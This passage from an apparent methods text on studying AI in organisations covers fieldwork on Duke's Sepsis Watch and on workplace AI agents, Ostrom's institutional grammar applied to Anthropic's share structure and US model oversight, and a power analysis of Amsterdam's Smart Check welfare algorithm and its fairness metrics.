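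A feature can also raise the score on such a test while making the tool less useful. The model's inputs included things that clinicians had already done, such as giving antibiotics or measuring lactate, a substance in the blood that can signal sepsis. Sendak reports that including such actions improved the model's performance, which makes sense because a doctor who orders these things may already suspect an infection. But the alert then partly repeats what the doctor already thinks, and an accuracy score counts it as correct even if it adds nothing new. One physician complained to Sandhu and colleagues that a call followed within the hour whenever he or she ordered blood cultures. The physician was guessing about how the model weighed its inputs, and admitted to not having been worried enough in such cases to start the full treatment, so the call might still have helped.

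The same limit applies when researchers test the model elsewhere. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on patient data from the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health. A later review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, describes the performance as strong. This is good evidence that the model can predict well in other health systems, but it doesn't show who at Summa would phone the doctors or whether the doctors would listen.

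Research on a different sepsis model suggests that it matters to patients whether nurses pass its warnings on to doctors. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compares two emergency departments before and after they introduced the model. Deaths from sepsis in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points. Patients got antibiotics sooner in the roughly 55% of cases where nurses reported passing on the warning. Nurses may have passed on the clearest cases, which doctors would have treated quickly anyway, so the difference in timing is only suggestive.

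The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which built Sepsis Watch, reports that the hospital has doubled its compliance with the three-hour treatment guidelines since the launch. Elish and Watkins's observation at Duke raised the question of whether the model caused this improvement, as Royer (2020) notes in a summary of their report. Regular calls from nurses may have kept sepsis in physicians' minds, whatever prompted the calls. Observation could not settle the question, but the hospital could randomly assign shifts to calls prompted by the model or by a simpler score, with the same nurses phoning in both. If treatment improved equally, that would suggest the nurses' calls mattered more than the deep learning.

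### Language models and agents at work

Ethnographers have since studied generative AI in work that is less tightly scripted than a sepsis call. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye studied an American technology company of about 200 people from April to December 2025 for *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026). They observed on site two days a week and held about forty interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*. The company supplied AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

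Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Because AI could fill gaps in their knowledge, they took over work that had belonged to other people. Some ran several AI agents at once while writing code themselves. The company's usage logs would have shown a lot of activity, which a manager could easily read as pure gain. An observer who kept coming back could more easily notice that each person's workload was gradually growing.

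The finding is plausible but preliminary. Ranganathan and Ye describe the research as in progress, and a study of one company can't show how much of the change came from AI rather than from something else, such as a demanding year. Researchers who are on site two days a week see little of what people do in the evening, so the claim about longer hours probably relies a good deal on the interviews.

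An AI agent that acts on its own initiative raises different problems. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 people from 11 teams at a large technology company, which placed an agent in more than 20 of its teams for five months. The agent had its own account, read the team's chat, and could file bug reports or schedule meetings without being asked. It struggled with each team's unwritten habits. Users disagreed about what sort of thing it was, and many felt it should earn its independence gradually.

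Qadri and colleagues interviewed people about a system in real use but did not observe them at length, so the study captured the disruptions that people noticed and remembered. The agent took part in more than 41,000 conversational turns, and an observer in the chat might have seen other disruptions that nobody thought to mention. The researchers took precautions that suit any study by insiders. They recruited people who disliked the agent as well as people who liked it, and they showed the developers, who co-wrote the paper, only the final findings and anonymised quotations. However, everyone involved worked for the same company.

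### People behave differently when watched

Observing people can change how they work. Researchers often call this the Hawthorne effect, after experiments at a factory near Chicago in the 1920s and 1930s. A nurse who knows that someone is noting the time of each call may phone sooner than usual.

People who are being observed may hide how they use AI as well as improve it. Participants in *Configuration Work* (2025) described censoring themselves at their workplaces, where much language model use was unsanctioned and workers concealed it or played it down. The researchers therefore invited people to a studio away from the office to redo their tasks and talk freely. Participants were more candid there, but the researchers could not see them work under ordinary conditions, such as with a manager nearby or a customer waiting.

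People may act differently when they are watched, and the most common remedy is to stay long enough for them to get used to the observer. This helps most where the work is too demanding for anyone to keep up a performance, as in an emergency department, and less where people are hiding something that could get them fired. The developers of Sepsis Watch report roughly thirty hours of observation, which is only two and a half twelve-hour shifts, so many of the staff can hardly have got used to being watched.

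Software logs allow a firmer check on whether the observer changes how people work. If nurses take 40 minutes to phone about a red card on unobserved shifts and 38 on observed ones, the observer has made little difference to their timing. If they take 15 minutes when observed, the fieldnotes describe unusual behaviour. The check covers only what the software records, which does not include the tone of a phone call.

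The researcher can also consider how being observed is likely to change people's behaviour. Nurses would presumably follow the official procedure more closely than usual, so Elish's presence probably did not cause the departures she found, such as delaying a call until a better moment. These departures may have been more common when she was away.

### The observer chooses what to record

Observers can't write down everything, and an anthropologist who expects to find undervalued labour will notice it sooner than an engineer would. One common check is to have a second person code the same notes independently. Disagreement shows that the categories are vague, but agreement is less informative because both coders are working from what the first observer chose to record.

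Researchers often stop interviewing when further interviews yield no new themes, as Sandhu and colleagues did. This is reasonable evidence that they have heard what people like their interviewees will say, but it can't reveal the views of people who did not volunteer.

Showing a draft to the people it describes catches factual mistakes and can lead to more modest claims. The project leader who read Elish's draft stressed that the team knew only that the model predicted a first episode of sepsis, at one hospital, before any transfer to intensive care. However, the people who control access may use the review to get criticism removed. Showing the draft to nurses as well as project leaders, and reporting where they disagree, reduces this risk.

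Another option is a time-and-motion study, in which an observer times each activity on a list prepared in advance. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* used this method at Singapore General Hospital to study software that drafts notes from consultations. Two observers with the same list should produce similar figures, so the results depend much less on what each observer chooses to record. But the list can miss activities that researchers don't expect. At Duke, nobody would have thought to include "asks how the doctor is feeling" until someone had sat with the nurses and heard them do it.

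## Institutional analysis: the rules around an AI system

Institutional analysis is the study of the official and unwritten rules around a decision. An analyst finds out which rules apply, who made them, who can change them and whether people follow them. Duke's nurses, for example, followed an official instruction to phone a physician about each red card, but they also followed unwritten rules, such as not calling during a shift change.

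The best-known version comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. She and her colleagues studied how communities manage fisheries, irrigation systems and other resources that people can ruin by taking too much. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) recounts that this research showed communities often do better than governments or private owners. Many scholars had doubted that small communities could prevent overuse by themselves. Other researchers have since applied Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework to hospitals, software projects and governments that use AI.

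### The action situation and its seven rules

The unit of analysis is the *action situation*, a setting in which people in particular roles choose what to do and jointly produce an outcome. A nurse's call to a physician is one example. Three things shape it: the physical and technical conditions (such as the hourly scores on the iPad), the community (nurses and physicians who often didn't know each other) and the rules. Ostrom sorted the rules into seven types, each of which determines a different part of the situation.

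| Type of rule | What it fixes | In the Sepsis Watch call |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Which roles exist | Rapid response nurse, emergency physician |
| Boundary | Who may enter or leave a role | The caller must belong to the rapid response team |
| Choice | What a person in a role may, must or must not do | The nurse must phone about a red card |
| Aggregation | How several people's choices become one decision | The physician decides, whatever the nurse thinks |
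| Information | What each person can know | Both can learn the score, but not the reasons for it |
| Payoff | What people gain or lose by their actions | A nurse who phones may annoy a senior colleague |
| Scope | Which outcomes the situation may or must produce | The call settles treatment for sepsis, not the patient's other care |

Choice rules, which prescribe actions, are easy to confuse with scope rules, which prescribe results. A rule that nurses must phone is a choice rule. A rule that every flagged patient must have a decision within an hour, however the staff manage it, would be a scope rule.

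Sorting the rules by type helps identify what a hospital could change. Duke's team changed a choice rule when it stopped requiring calls about patients already in treatment. Physicians who wanted to know why the model had flagged someone were complaining about a lack of information, which fewer calls would not fix.

Ostrom also separated three levels of rules. *Operational* rules govern daily activity, such as the phone call. *Collective-choice* rules determine who may change the operational rules and how. *Constitutional* rules determine who may change the collective-choice rules. Not all researchers use these definitions. *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (Albous, Alboloushi and Lacheret, 2025) defines constitutional rules as those that assign authority and collective-choice rules as those that specify how people exercise it. Two analysts could therefore put the same rule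 on different levels, so a study has to state which definitions it uses.

### Splitting a rule into its parts

Sue Crawford and Ostrom devised the *institutional grammar* to compare rules more exactly. Frantz and Siddiki (2022), in *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook*, give the current version, which divides a rule about conduct into up to six parts. Duke's instruction breaks down like this:

- *Attributes*, the person responsible: the rapid response nurse
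- *Deontic*, how strongly the rule compels or forbids: must
- *Aim*, the action: phone
- *Object*, who or what receives the action: the emergency physician
- *Context*, when and how the rule applies: when a red or black card appears
- *Or else*, the consequence of a violation: none known

Only the attributes, aim and context are essential, and a coder may infer them if the text leaves them implicit. The parts missing from a statement are often the most informative. In Crawford and Ostrom's original scheme, a statement with an "or else" is a rule, one with a "must" but no "or else" is a norm, and one with neither is a shared strategy. On this evidence, Duke's instruction would be a norm, which fits the nurses' freedom to delay and combine their calls.

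Frantz and Siddiki also code *constitutive* statements, which create or define something rather than direct anyone's actions, such as "The response team consists of senior nurses". Organisations' founding documents contain many of these, and an analyst who looked only for "must" and "may" would miss them.

### Anthropic's control rules

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Two special shares determine who sits on its board, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors through the single Class T share. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Holders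 of ordinary Class A shares divide the remaining 49.9%, so they cannot outvote the Class F share even if they are unanimous.

The table sorts the main rules by type. The rules on choosing and notifying trustees come from Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and may have changed since.

| Type of rule | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|
| Position | Trustee, director, member of the founders' company, holder of each class of share |
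| Boundary | Trustees elect their successors |
| Choice | The trust may elect and remove most of the directors |
| Aggregation | The Class F share counts for 50.1% of general votes |
| Information | The trust must receive notice of certain major actions |
| Payoff | Class T and Class F shares earn their holders no money |
| Scope | Directors must balance investors' returns, the interests of people affected and a stated public benefit |

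The two special shares operate at the constitutional level because they determine who chooses the people who run the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the levels below. The board supervises the executives, and the executives and staff decide how to train, release and price Claude. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so blaming the trustees for one of Claude's refusals overlooks the two levels below them.

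Parsing a single rule can reveal consequences that are easy to miss in a summary. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports a rule for deadlocks among the founders. The founders' company (attributes) must (deontic) cast (aim) the Class F votes (object) in the same proportions as the Class A votes when no majority of founders agrees how to vote (context). If the Class A votes divide 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal, the founders' 50.1% divides the same way and the proposal passes with 60% of the total, so the Class A holders decide the outcome when the founders are deadlocked.

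The founders are among those holders. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. The seven founders together therefore own roughly 10%, and would keep the votes from those shares in a deadlock.

The rules surrounding the deadlock rule also show how few people can be decisive. Four of the seven founders are enough to direct the 50.1%, and if exactly three remained, two of them could decide any general vote. The Class F share disappears once the company has had fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days. This is a constitutive statement because it ends something and obliges nobody to act. According to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows down any attempt to replace the directors.

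According to Fortune, Anthropic also bars trustees from directly holding company stock. The attributes are the trustees, the deontic is "may not", the aim is to hold directly and the object is the stock. The ban covers direct holdings, so a coder would next look for a rule about indirect ones, such as shares in a fund that owns the stock. The coder would also look for a penalty for breaking the ban.

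### What the documents leave out

The trust is entitled to elect a majority of the board, but its directors may not be in the majority on a given day, so reading only the rule can mislead. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, listed the members of the board on 7 October, before the filing. The trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four had been vacant since a resignation in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, who could normally break a tie. The trust's directors therefore could not have outvoted the others by themselves. The trust could have changed this by filling the seat, and the directors may never have divided along those lines.

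The same post pointed out that some of the rules, those in the trust's governing agreement and a separate voting agreement, were unpublished. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reported that the terms governing the trust were still undisclosed.

An analyst also has to record the date of each rule. In 2023 Anthropic announced that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this as a failsafe against the trustees, with a threshold that rises over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. These groups have different interests, and an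 analyst who relied on the 2023 announcement would misidentify who can overrule the trust.

Even a complete and current set of documents would not show whether trustees consult the founders before choosing a director, whether the founders usually vote together, or whether any director has ever changed a decision to release a model. Researchers could learn this from minutes and interviews, but AI companies rarely give outsiders that access.

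### A voluntary framework in the United States

Ostrom described rules in use as the "dos and don'ts" that people learn in practice, which may not be written down. American oversight of the most advanced AI models in 2026 shows how far rules in use can differ from rules in form.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in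 practice.

Writing both rules in the grammar shows exactly how they differ. On paper, a developer *may* give the government early access and faces no consequence if it declines. In practice, the rule seems closer to "a developer *must* have the government's agreement before a wide release, *or else* the government may force it to withdraw the model." The "or else" comes from export law, so a coder who parsed only the executive order would have missed it.

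Two episodes are weak evidence for a general rule. The government might have been reacting to something particular about those models, in which case other developers would have no reason to expect the same treatment. The case for a rule in use would be stronger if developers that had received no request began delaying releases until officials were satisfied, or if their lawyers advised them to. It would be weaker if a company released a comparable model without consulting anyone and nothing happened.

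### Clinics, software projects and Gulf governments

In *'Team-in-the-loop'*, Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023) applied Ostrom's rule types to the supervision of clinical decisions in England and Wales. They found that a team usually provides oversight in hospitals, whereas proposals for regulating AI often require a "human in the loop", one person who can intervene. A named consultant is responsible for each patient, senior doctors question junior ones about their reasoning, and specialists from several disciplines meet to agree on treatment.

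AI could weaken this arrangement in a different way under each type of rule. Under the information rules, a junior doctor must be able to explain a recommendation, which is difficult if it came from an opaque model. Under the boundary rules, doctors earn the right to supervise by doing the work themselves, so automating that work could leave the next generation less able to notice a model's mistakes. Under the position rules, the problem was the low status of data specialists. They could question an AI system in team meetings, but an earlier health service report had found that the pay scale classed them as administrative or clerical staff and that few held senior posts.

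Morgan and colleagues relied mainly on published literature and did no fieldwork, so their results are better read as predictions about rules in use than as observations. The unexplained alerts at Duke give some support to their prediction about information. The rules also don't fit neatly into the seven types. Legal liability, for example, appears in the discussion of position, boundary and aggregation rules, but is arguably a payoff.

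Software projects are easier to study because they keep a dated record of every change to their documents. *From Collaboration to Regulation* (Qiu, Yang and Zhou, 2026) examines PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, three projects that produce free software for building deep learning models. The study covers 109 documents and more than 1,700 recorded changes, and sorts the rules into 17 themes under Ostrom's seven types. Rules about daily work, such as how to submit code, were common to all three projects and generally appeared early and changed often. Rules about who holds which role, and how to obtain one, varied more between projects, and many appeared later and changed less.

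The evidence supports only the claim that these projects wrote down their hierarchy late; it may have existed earlier. Qiu and colleagues date only when the hierarchy was documented, and they note that maintainers often don't write a rule until a problem has arisen.

Albous and colleagues used the framework to explain why AI adoption differed between Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, drawing on 62 public documents and 39 interviews with officials. Both countries had money for AI, but the Emirates had hundreds of services in operation while Kuwait's projects remained pilots. In Dubai, a decree required agencies to join a shared data system, and one office monitored compliance. In Kuwait, each ministry could veto the sharing of its data, and unspent AI budgets lapsed. They conclude that coherent rules mattered more than wealth, and they identify four mechanisms behind the gap: concentrated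 authority, credible sanctions, official enthusiasm for innovation, and rules that let agencies reinvest their savings.

The study makes a good case that wealth was not sufficient. It cannot show which of the four mechanisms mattered, because the Emirates had all of them and Kuwait had none. The two countries also differ in other ways, including the strength of Kuwait's parliament. The number of services in operation is also weak evidence of whether citizens are better off. Albous and colleagues acknowledge something similar in finding that efficiency served social goals only where enforceable safeguards backed it.

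### Procedures adopted for legitimacy

Organisations can adopt a rule in good faith and still carry on as though it did not exist. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Regulators, investors and professional bodies expect organisations to have certain offices and procedures. An organisation that sets them up gains legitimacy, and with it funding or freedom from scrutiny, whether or not they improve its work. When the procedures are slow or conflict with one another, managers can keep them in place formally while staff work as before. Meyer and Rowan called this *decoupling*. It can happen without a conspiracy, because people may sincerely assume that the procedures work and so never check.

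Lauren Edelman, another sociologist, studied American employers after the civil rights laws of the 1960s. The laws were vague about what counted as compliance, so many employers created equal opportunity offices and written policies to show that they were paying attention to the law. Edelman and her colleagues later found that judges increasingly accepted such offices and policies as evidence of compliance, often without examining whether they worked. Symbolic compliance can thus change what the law requires in practice.

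Albous and colleagues say that what critics of AI policy call "ethics-washing" typically arises when national strategies praise ethical principles but impose no sanctions, and governments let them stand in for binding law or independent oversight. In the grammar's terms, these strategies have no "or else". A missing "or else" is a useful warning sign of ethics-washing but doesn't prove it, since people also follow norms that carry no penalty. Penalties can also be symbolic if nobody ever applies them.

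Suppose an AI company requires a safety review before each release, and all 40 reviews so far have ended in approval. The review might be a formality, or developers might take it so seriously that they fix every problem beforehand. Both would produce the same approval rate, so a researcher needs evidence that would differ between them. She could check whether developers changed models while preparing for a review, whether the company announced release dates before the reviews had finished, and whether reviewers had enough time and access to find a serious fault. If the company always announced the dates first and developers never changed a model, decoupling (a formal rule having little effect on practice) would be the better explanation.

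### Whether coding rules misses power and informal conduct

Critics of rule-coding object that it captures what organisations write down but misses what people do, especially when powerful people ignore the rules. Defenders can reply that the framework was never limited to documents. Ostrom was interested in rules in use, and Noori and colleagues point out that a statement in the institutional grammar can be unwritten and need not be enforceable.

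This is a good defence of the theory but a weaker one of current practice. Researchers tend to use documents because they are easy to collect and software can code them in bulk. Noori and colleagues themselves compared the first and latest versions of the governance files of 637 open-source projects. Over time, projects added roles and responsibilities, and the rules covered them more evenly. But the data would look the same whether a project's founder obeyed the file or ignored it. Albous and colleagues reduced this problem by interviewing officials, though officials may also overstate how well the rules work.

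Counting can also conceal inequality within the text. Noori and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which for two roles is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of statements about the first role. If nine statements out of ten concern the founder, *H* is about 0.47. If five concern the founder and five the contributors, *H* reaches its maximum of 1. But those ten statements might consist of five things that the founder may decide and five that contributors must do. The attention would be equal and the authority would not. The grammar can detect this, provided that the researcher examines which role goes with "may" and which with "must" and does not stop at the totals.

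The method can also cover informal conduct if the analyst asks about it. After coding the written rules, she can ask staff what would happen if they broke each one, and who has done so without consequences. If a nurse answers "nothing, as long as you phone eventually", she has described a rule in use that is missing from the official procedure. Asking staff takes more time than downloading files, and in a large organisation it may be practical only for the few rules that most affect the outcome.

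Power is harder to analyse this way. Aggregation rules set how much each vote counts, and analysis at the constitutional level covers who wrote the rules, but both concern decisions that somebody made. A coder can establish that Anthropic's Class A shareholders have 49.9% of the vote, but not which proposals they held back because 49.9% is not enough to win.

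## Power analysis: who decides, who gains and who can object

In a power analysis, a researcher finds out who controls the decisions about an AI system, who benefits from those decisions, and how the people affected can respond. The researcher also looks for conflicts that never reach a vote. Theorists define power in several ways, and each definition leads the researcher to different evidence.

### Winning decisions, setting the agenda and shaping wants

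The political theorist Steven Lukes described three dimensions of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). The most visible is *winning decisions*, where two groups openly disagree and one regularly gets its way. Robert Dahl and his colleagues checked in New Haven, Connecticut, whether a supposed ruling elite usually prevailed on the main issues. They found that different groups prevailed on different issues, and concluded that no such elite existed. The great advantage of this approach is that it can disprove a suspicion that a hidden group rules.

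Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that Dahl had considered only the issues that came up for decision. Powerful people can also *set the agenda*, for example by using procedure to keep a group's complaint from being heard. A researcher counting votes would miss this conflict but would learn of it by talking to the group.

Lukes argued that the powerful can also prevent complaints, intentionally or not, by shaping what people want. This belongs in a power analysis mainly because control may be most complete where nobody objects to it. A researcher who relies on complaints would mistake such control for contentment.

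It is hard to tell real approval from approval that power has shaped. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power* (2013) reports the criticism that Lukes defines people's interests by hypothetical desires, which leaves an observer to decide what they would really want. James Scott, who examined slavery, serfdom and caste, argued that subordinate people often pretend to consent while dissenting in private. A researcher can check whether people start to object once they learn how a system scored them, or once they can speak without risk. If people still approve when they are well informed and safe, there is little reason to think power shaped their wants.

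### Power that its holder does not use

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes slaves whose master is kind and mostly leaves them alone. If freedom means that nobody interferes, these slaves are fairly free, and a slave who learns to stay on the master's good side becomes freer. Philip Pettit and other "republican" philosophers reject this conclusion. They define freedom as the absence of *domination*, where domination means exposure to another's unchecked power. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), Pettit holds that being subject to someone's will is domination even if that person is benevolent.

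Republican theorists disagree about what checks power. Some think that effective rules known to everyone are enough, while others require that the affected people control the power themselves, directly or indirectly. A city that followed published rules for scoring welfare applicants could satisfy the first group, but it would not satisfy the second if the applicants had no say in the rules.

Critics object that domination is only an obscure name for the risk of interference. Pettit replies that this risk can fall either because the master becomes kinder or because he has less power. In a welfare office, for example, investigations may be rare because the current manager is lenient. A new manager could change that in a day, whereas a legal limit would protect applicants under either manager.

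Rules cannot entirely remove officials' discretion, so republican theorists want officials to give reasons the public can debate, everyone to have an equal opportunity to object, and an impartial body to hear the objections.

### Power that nobody directs

Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, describes Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer has bought her building. She works in a suburban mall, and most of the suburban flats she can afford are across the city from it, so she spends her savings on a down payment for a car to commute. She finds a flat, but the landlord wants the standard local deposit of three months' rent, which she can't pay, and she faces homelessness.

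Nobody in this story breaks a rule or means any harm. Lenders, planners, brokers and buyers act as they usually do, and a shortage of decent cheap housing is the predictable result. Young calls this *structural* injustice. A researcher who looked only for a culprit would find none and might attribute Sandy's situation to bad luck. Software could have a similar effect. If most landlords in a city used the same screening tool, a tenant with a poor score could be refused nearly every flat, even though each landlord had rejected only one application.

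Young accepts that researchers usually cannot trace which person's action caused which part of a structural outcome. Claims about structural causes are therefore hard to test in a single case, but a researcher can compare places, such as cities with different limits on rental deposits.

### A procedure for actors and decisions

These ideas lead to a procedure that a researcher can apply to any AI system.

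1. **List the actors.** Include whoever commissioned and paid for the system, and people it affects who have no formal role.
2. **List the decisions about the system.** These include whether to build it, what it should predict, where to set the cut-off and when to stop. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) also asks who classifies people into groups and who picks the objective function, the quantity that training tries to improve.
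3. **Ask five questions about each decision.** Who sets its goal? Who can stop it? Who bears the errors? Who can see the reasons? Who can appeal or leave?
4. **Compare the answers before and after deployment.** The comparison should be with the process that the system replaced, which may have been worse.

The questions about goals and stopping cover open decisions and the agenda. The researcher tests for domination by asking about reasons, appeal and leaving. Domination is greater where people cannot go elsewhere. For example, a bank's customer may be able to try another bank, but a welfare applicant has no other welfare office to try. To find structural power, the researcher also asks what limited the people who made each decision.

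The procedure requires *studying up*, which means examining those who commission and profit from a system as well as those subjected to it. *Beyond Algorithmic Bias* (2021) takes the term from the anthropologist Laura Nader (1972) and notes that in 2020 Barabas and colleagues urged researchers on algorithmic fairness to adopt the practice. Interviews with welfare recipients can show what an investigation is like, but not why officials chose to look for overpayments rather than for people who miss out on benefits. The researcher therefore also needs budgets, minutes and interviews with the officials, which can be difficult to get because powerful people can refuse to cooperate.

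### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated a case where officials did not refuse. In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications should be investigated. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes the MIT Technology Review story.

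The city was trying to avoid another childcare benefits scandal. In 2019 the public learned that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. According to the Pulitzer Center, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Other counts are closer to 26,000. Officials demanded that parents repay their benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, and many families fell into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

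In Amsterdam's existing process, a caseworker passed suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit an applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening, so that there would be fewer investigations and a higher share would find errors. The city projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because applicants who receive too much have to repay the excess.

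The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It learned from 3,400 past investigations. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, states that one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, about two years after design began. Its members got the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". They called the algorithm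 disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city could fairly answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common. It did not need the council's agreement and went ahead with the experiment.

Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm. This is accurate, since the council did change the model, but the city rejected the council's main demand, which was to stop.

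### The attempt to remove bias, and the pilot

The city tested its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

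The developers responded by reweighting the training data on past applicants. They gave more weight to Western nationals whose cases had deserved investigation and to non-Western nationals whose cases had not, and less weight to everyone else. This almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western nationals.

The pilot lasted about three months in mid-2023 (April to July according to the register, June to August according to Lighthouse Reports). The model screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time investigations followed. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed closer review. The bias also reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others.

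These results are less certain than they look. The Pulitzer Center's account has a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier work. The numbers were also small, and the 22% gap means little without the underlying counts. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, chance would produce such a gap less than 5% of the time.

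Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, admitted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. The project's staff wanted perhaps another year of testing. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later explained that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

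### What a fairness metric could settle

Amsterdam chose to equalise the *false positive share*, the fraction of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It reasoned that this would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the first model.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged applicants, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
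| False positive share | Wrongly flagged applicants, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, out of all those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. The others point the opposite way.

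Let *s* be a group's false positive share and *p* the fraction of its applications that deserve investigation. The false positive rate is then

*s* / (1 − *p*).

The figures in the table imply that *p* was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had met its target exactly by lowering *s* to 13.7% for the non-Dutch group, the false positive rate would have been 34% for that group and 26% for Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would still have been more likely to face an investigation.

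Reducing bias by one definition does not always increase it by another, although Lighthouse Reports concludes that it does. In this example, false positive shares and false positive rates cannot both be equal, but equalising the shares still shrinks the gap in the rates from 18 points to 8. In Amsterdam, however, reweighting widened the gap in the false discovery rate.

The metric was useful because it revealed the first model's bias before the model could affect anyone. The city also applied it to its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. But somebody had to choose the definition and the groups. The city did not check parents, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had made the model less fair to them. The calculation also depends on *p*, which comes from investigators' past judgements, and the city admitted these were open to interpretation.

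The members of the Participation Council wanted to know whether the city should use such a system at all, a question that even a perfect score would not have answered. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, thought that politicians should have debated what kinds of profiling were justified. Her council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin, and it was not asked to vote.

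### Whether Smart Check shifted power

The five questions give the following comparison for the screening of applications.

| Question | With caseworkers | With Smart Check |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | City officials, within national law | The same officials, who also choose the cut-off and the fairness measure |
| Who can stop it? | The city's political leaders | The same leaders; the Participation Council can only advise |
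| Who bears the errors? | Applicants, with women and Dutch nationals wrongly flagged more often | Much the same groups, with more people flagged |
| Who can see the reasons? | Mainly the caseworker | Staff can see which data led to a flag, and outsiders have inspected the model |
| Who can appeal or leave? | Applicants can go to court but have no other provider | The same |

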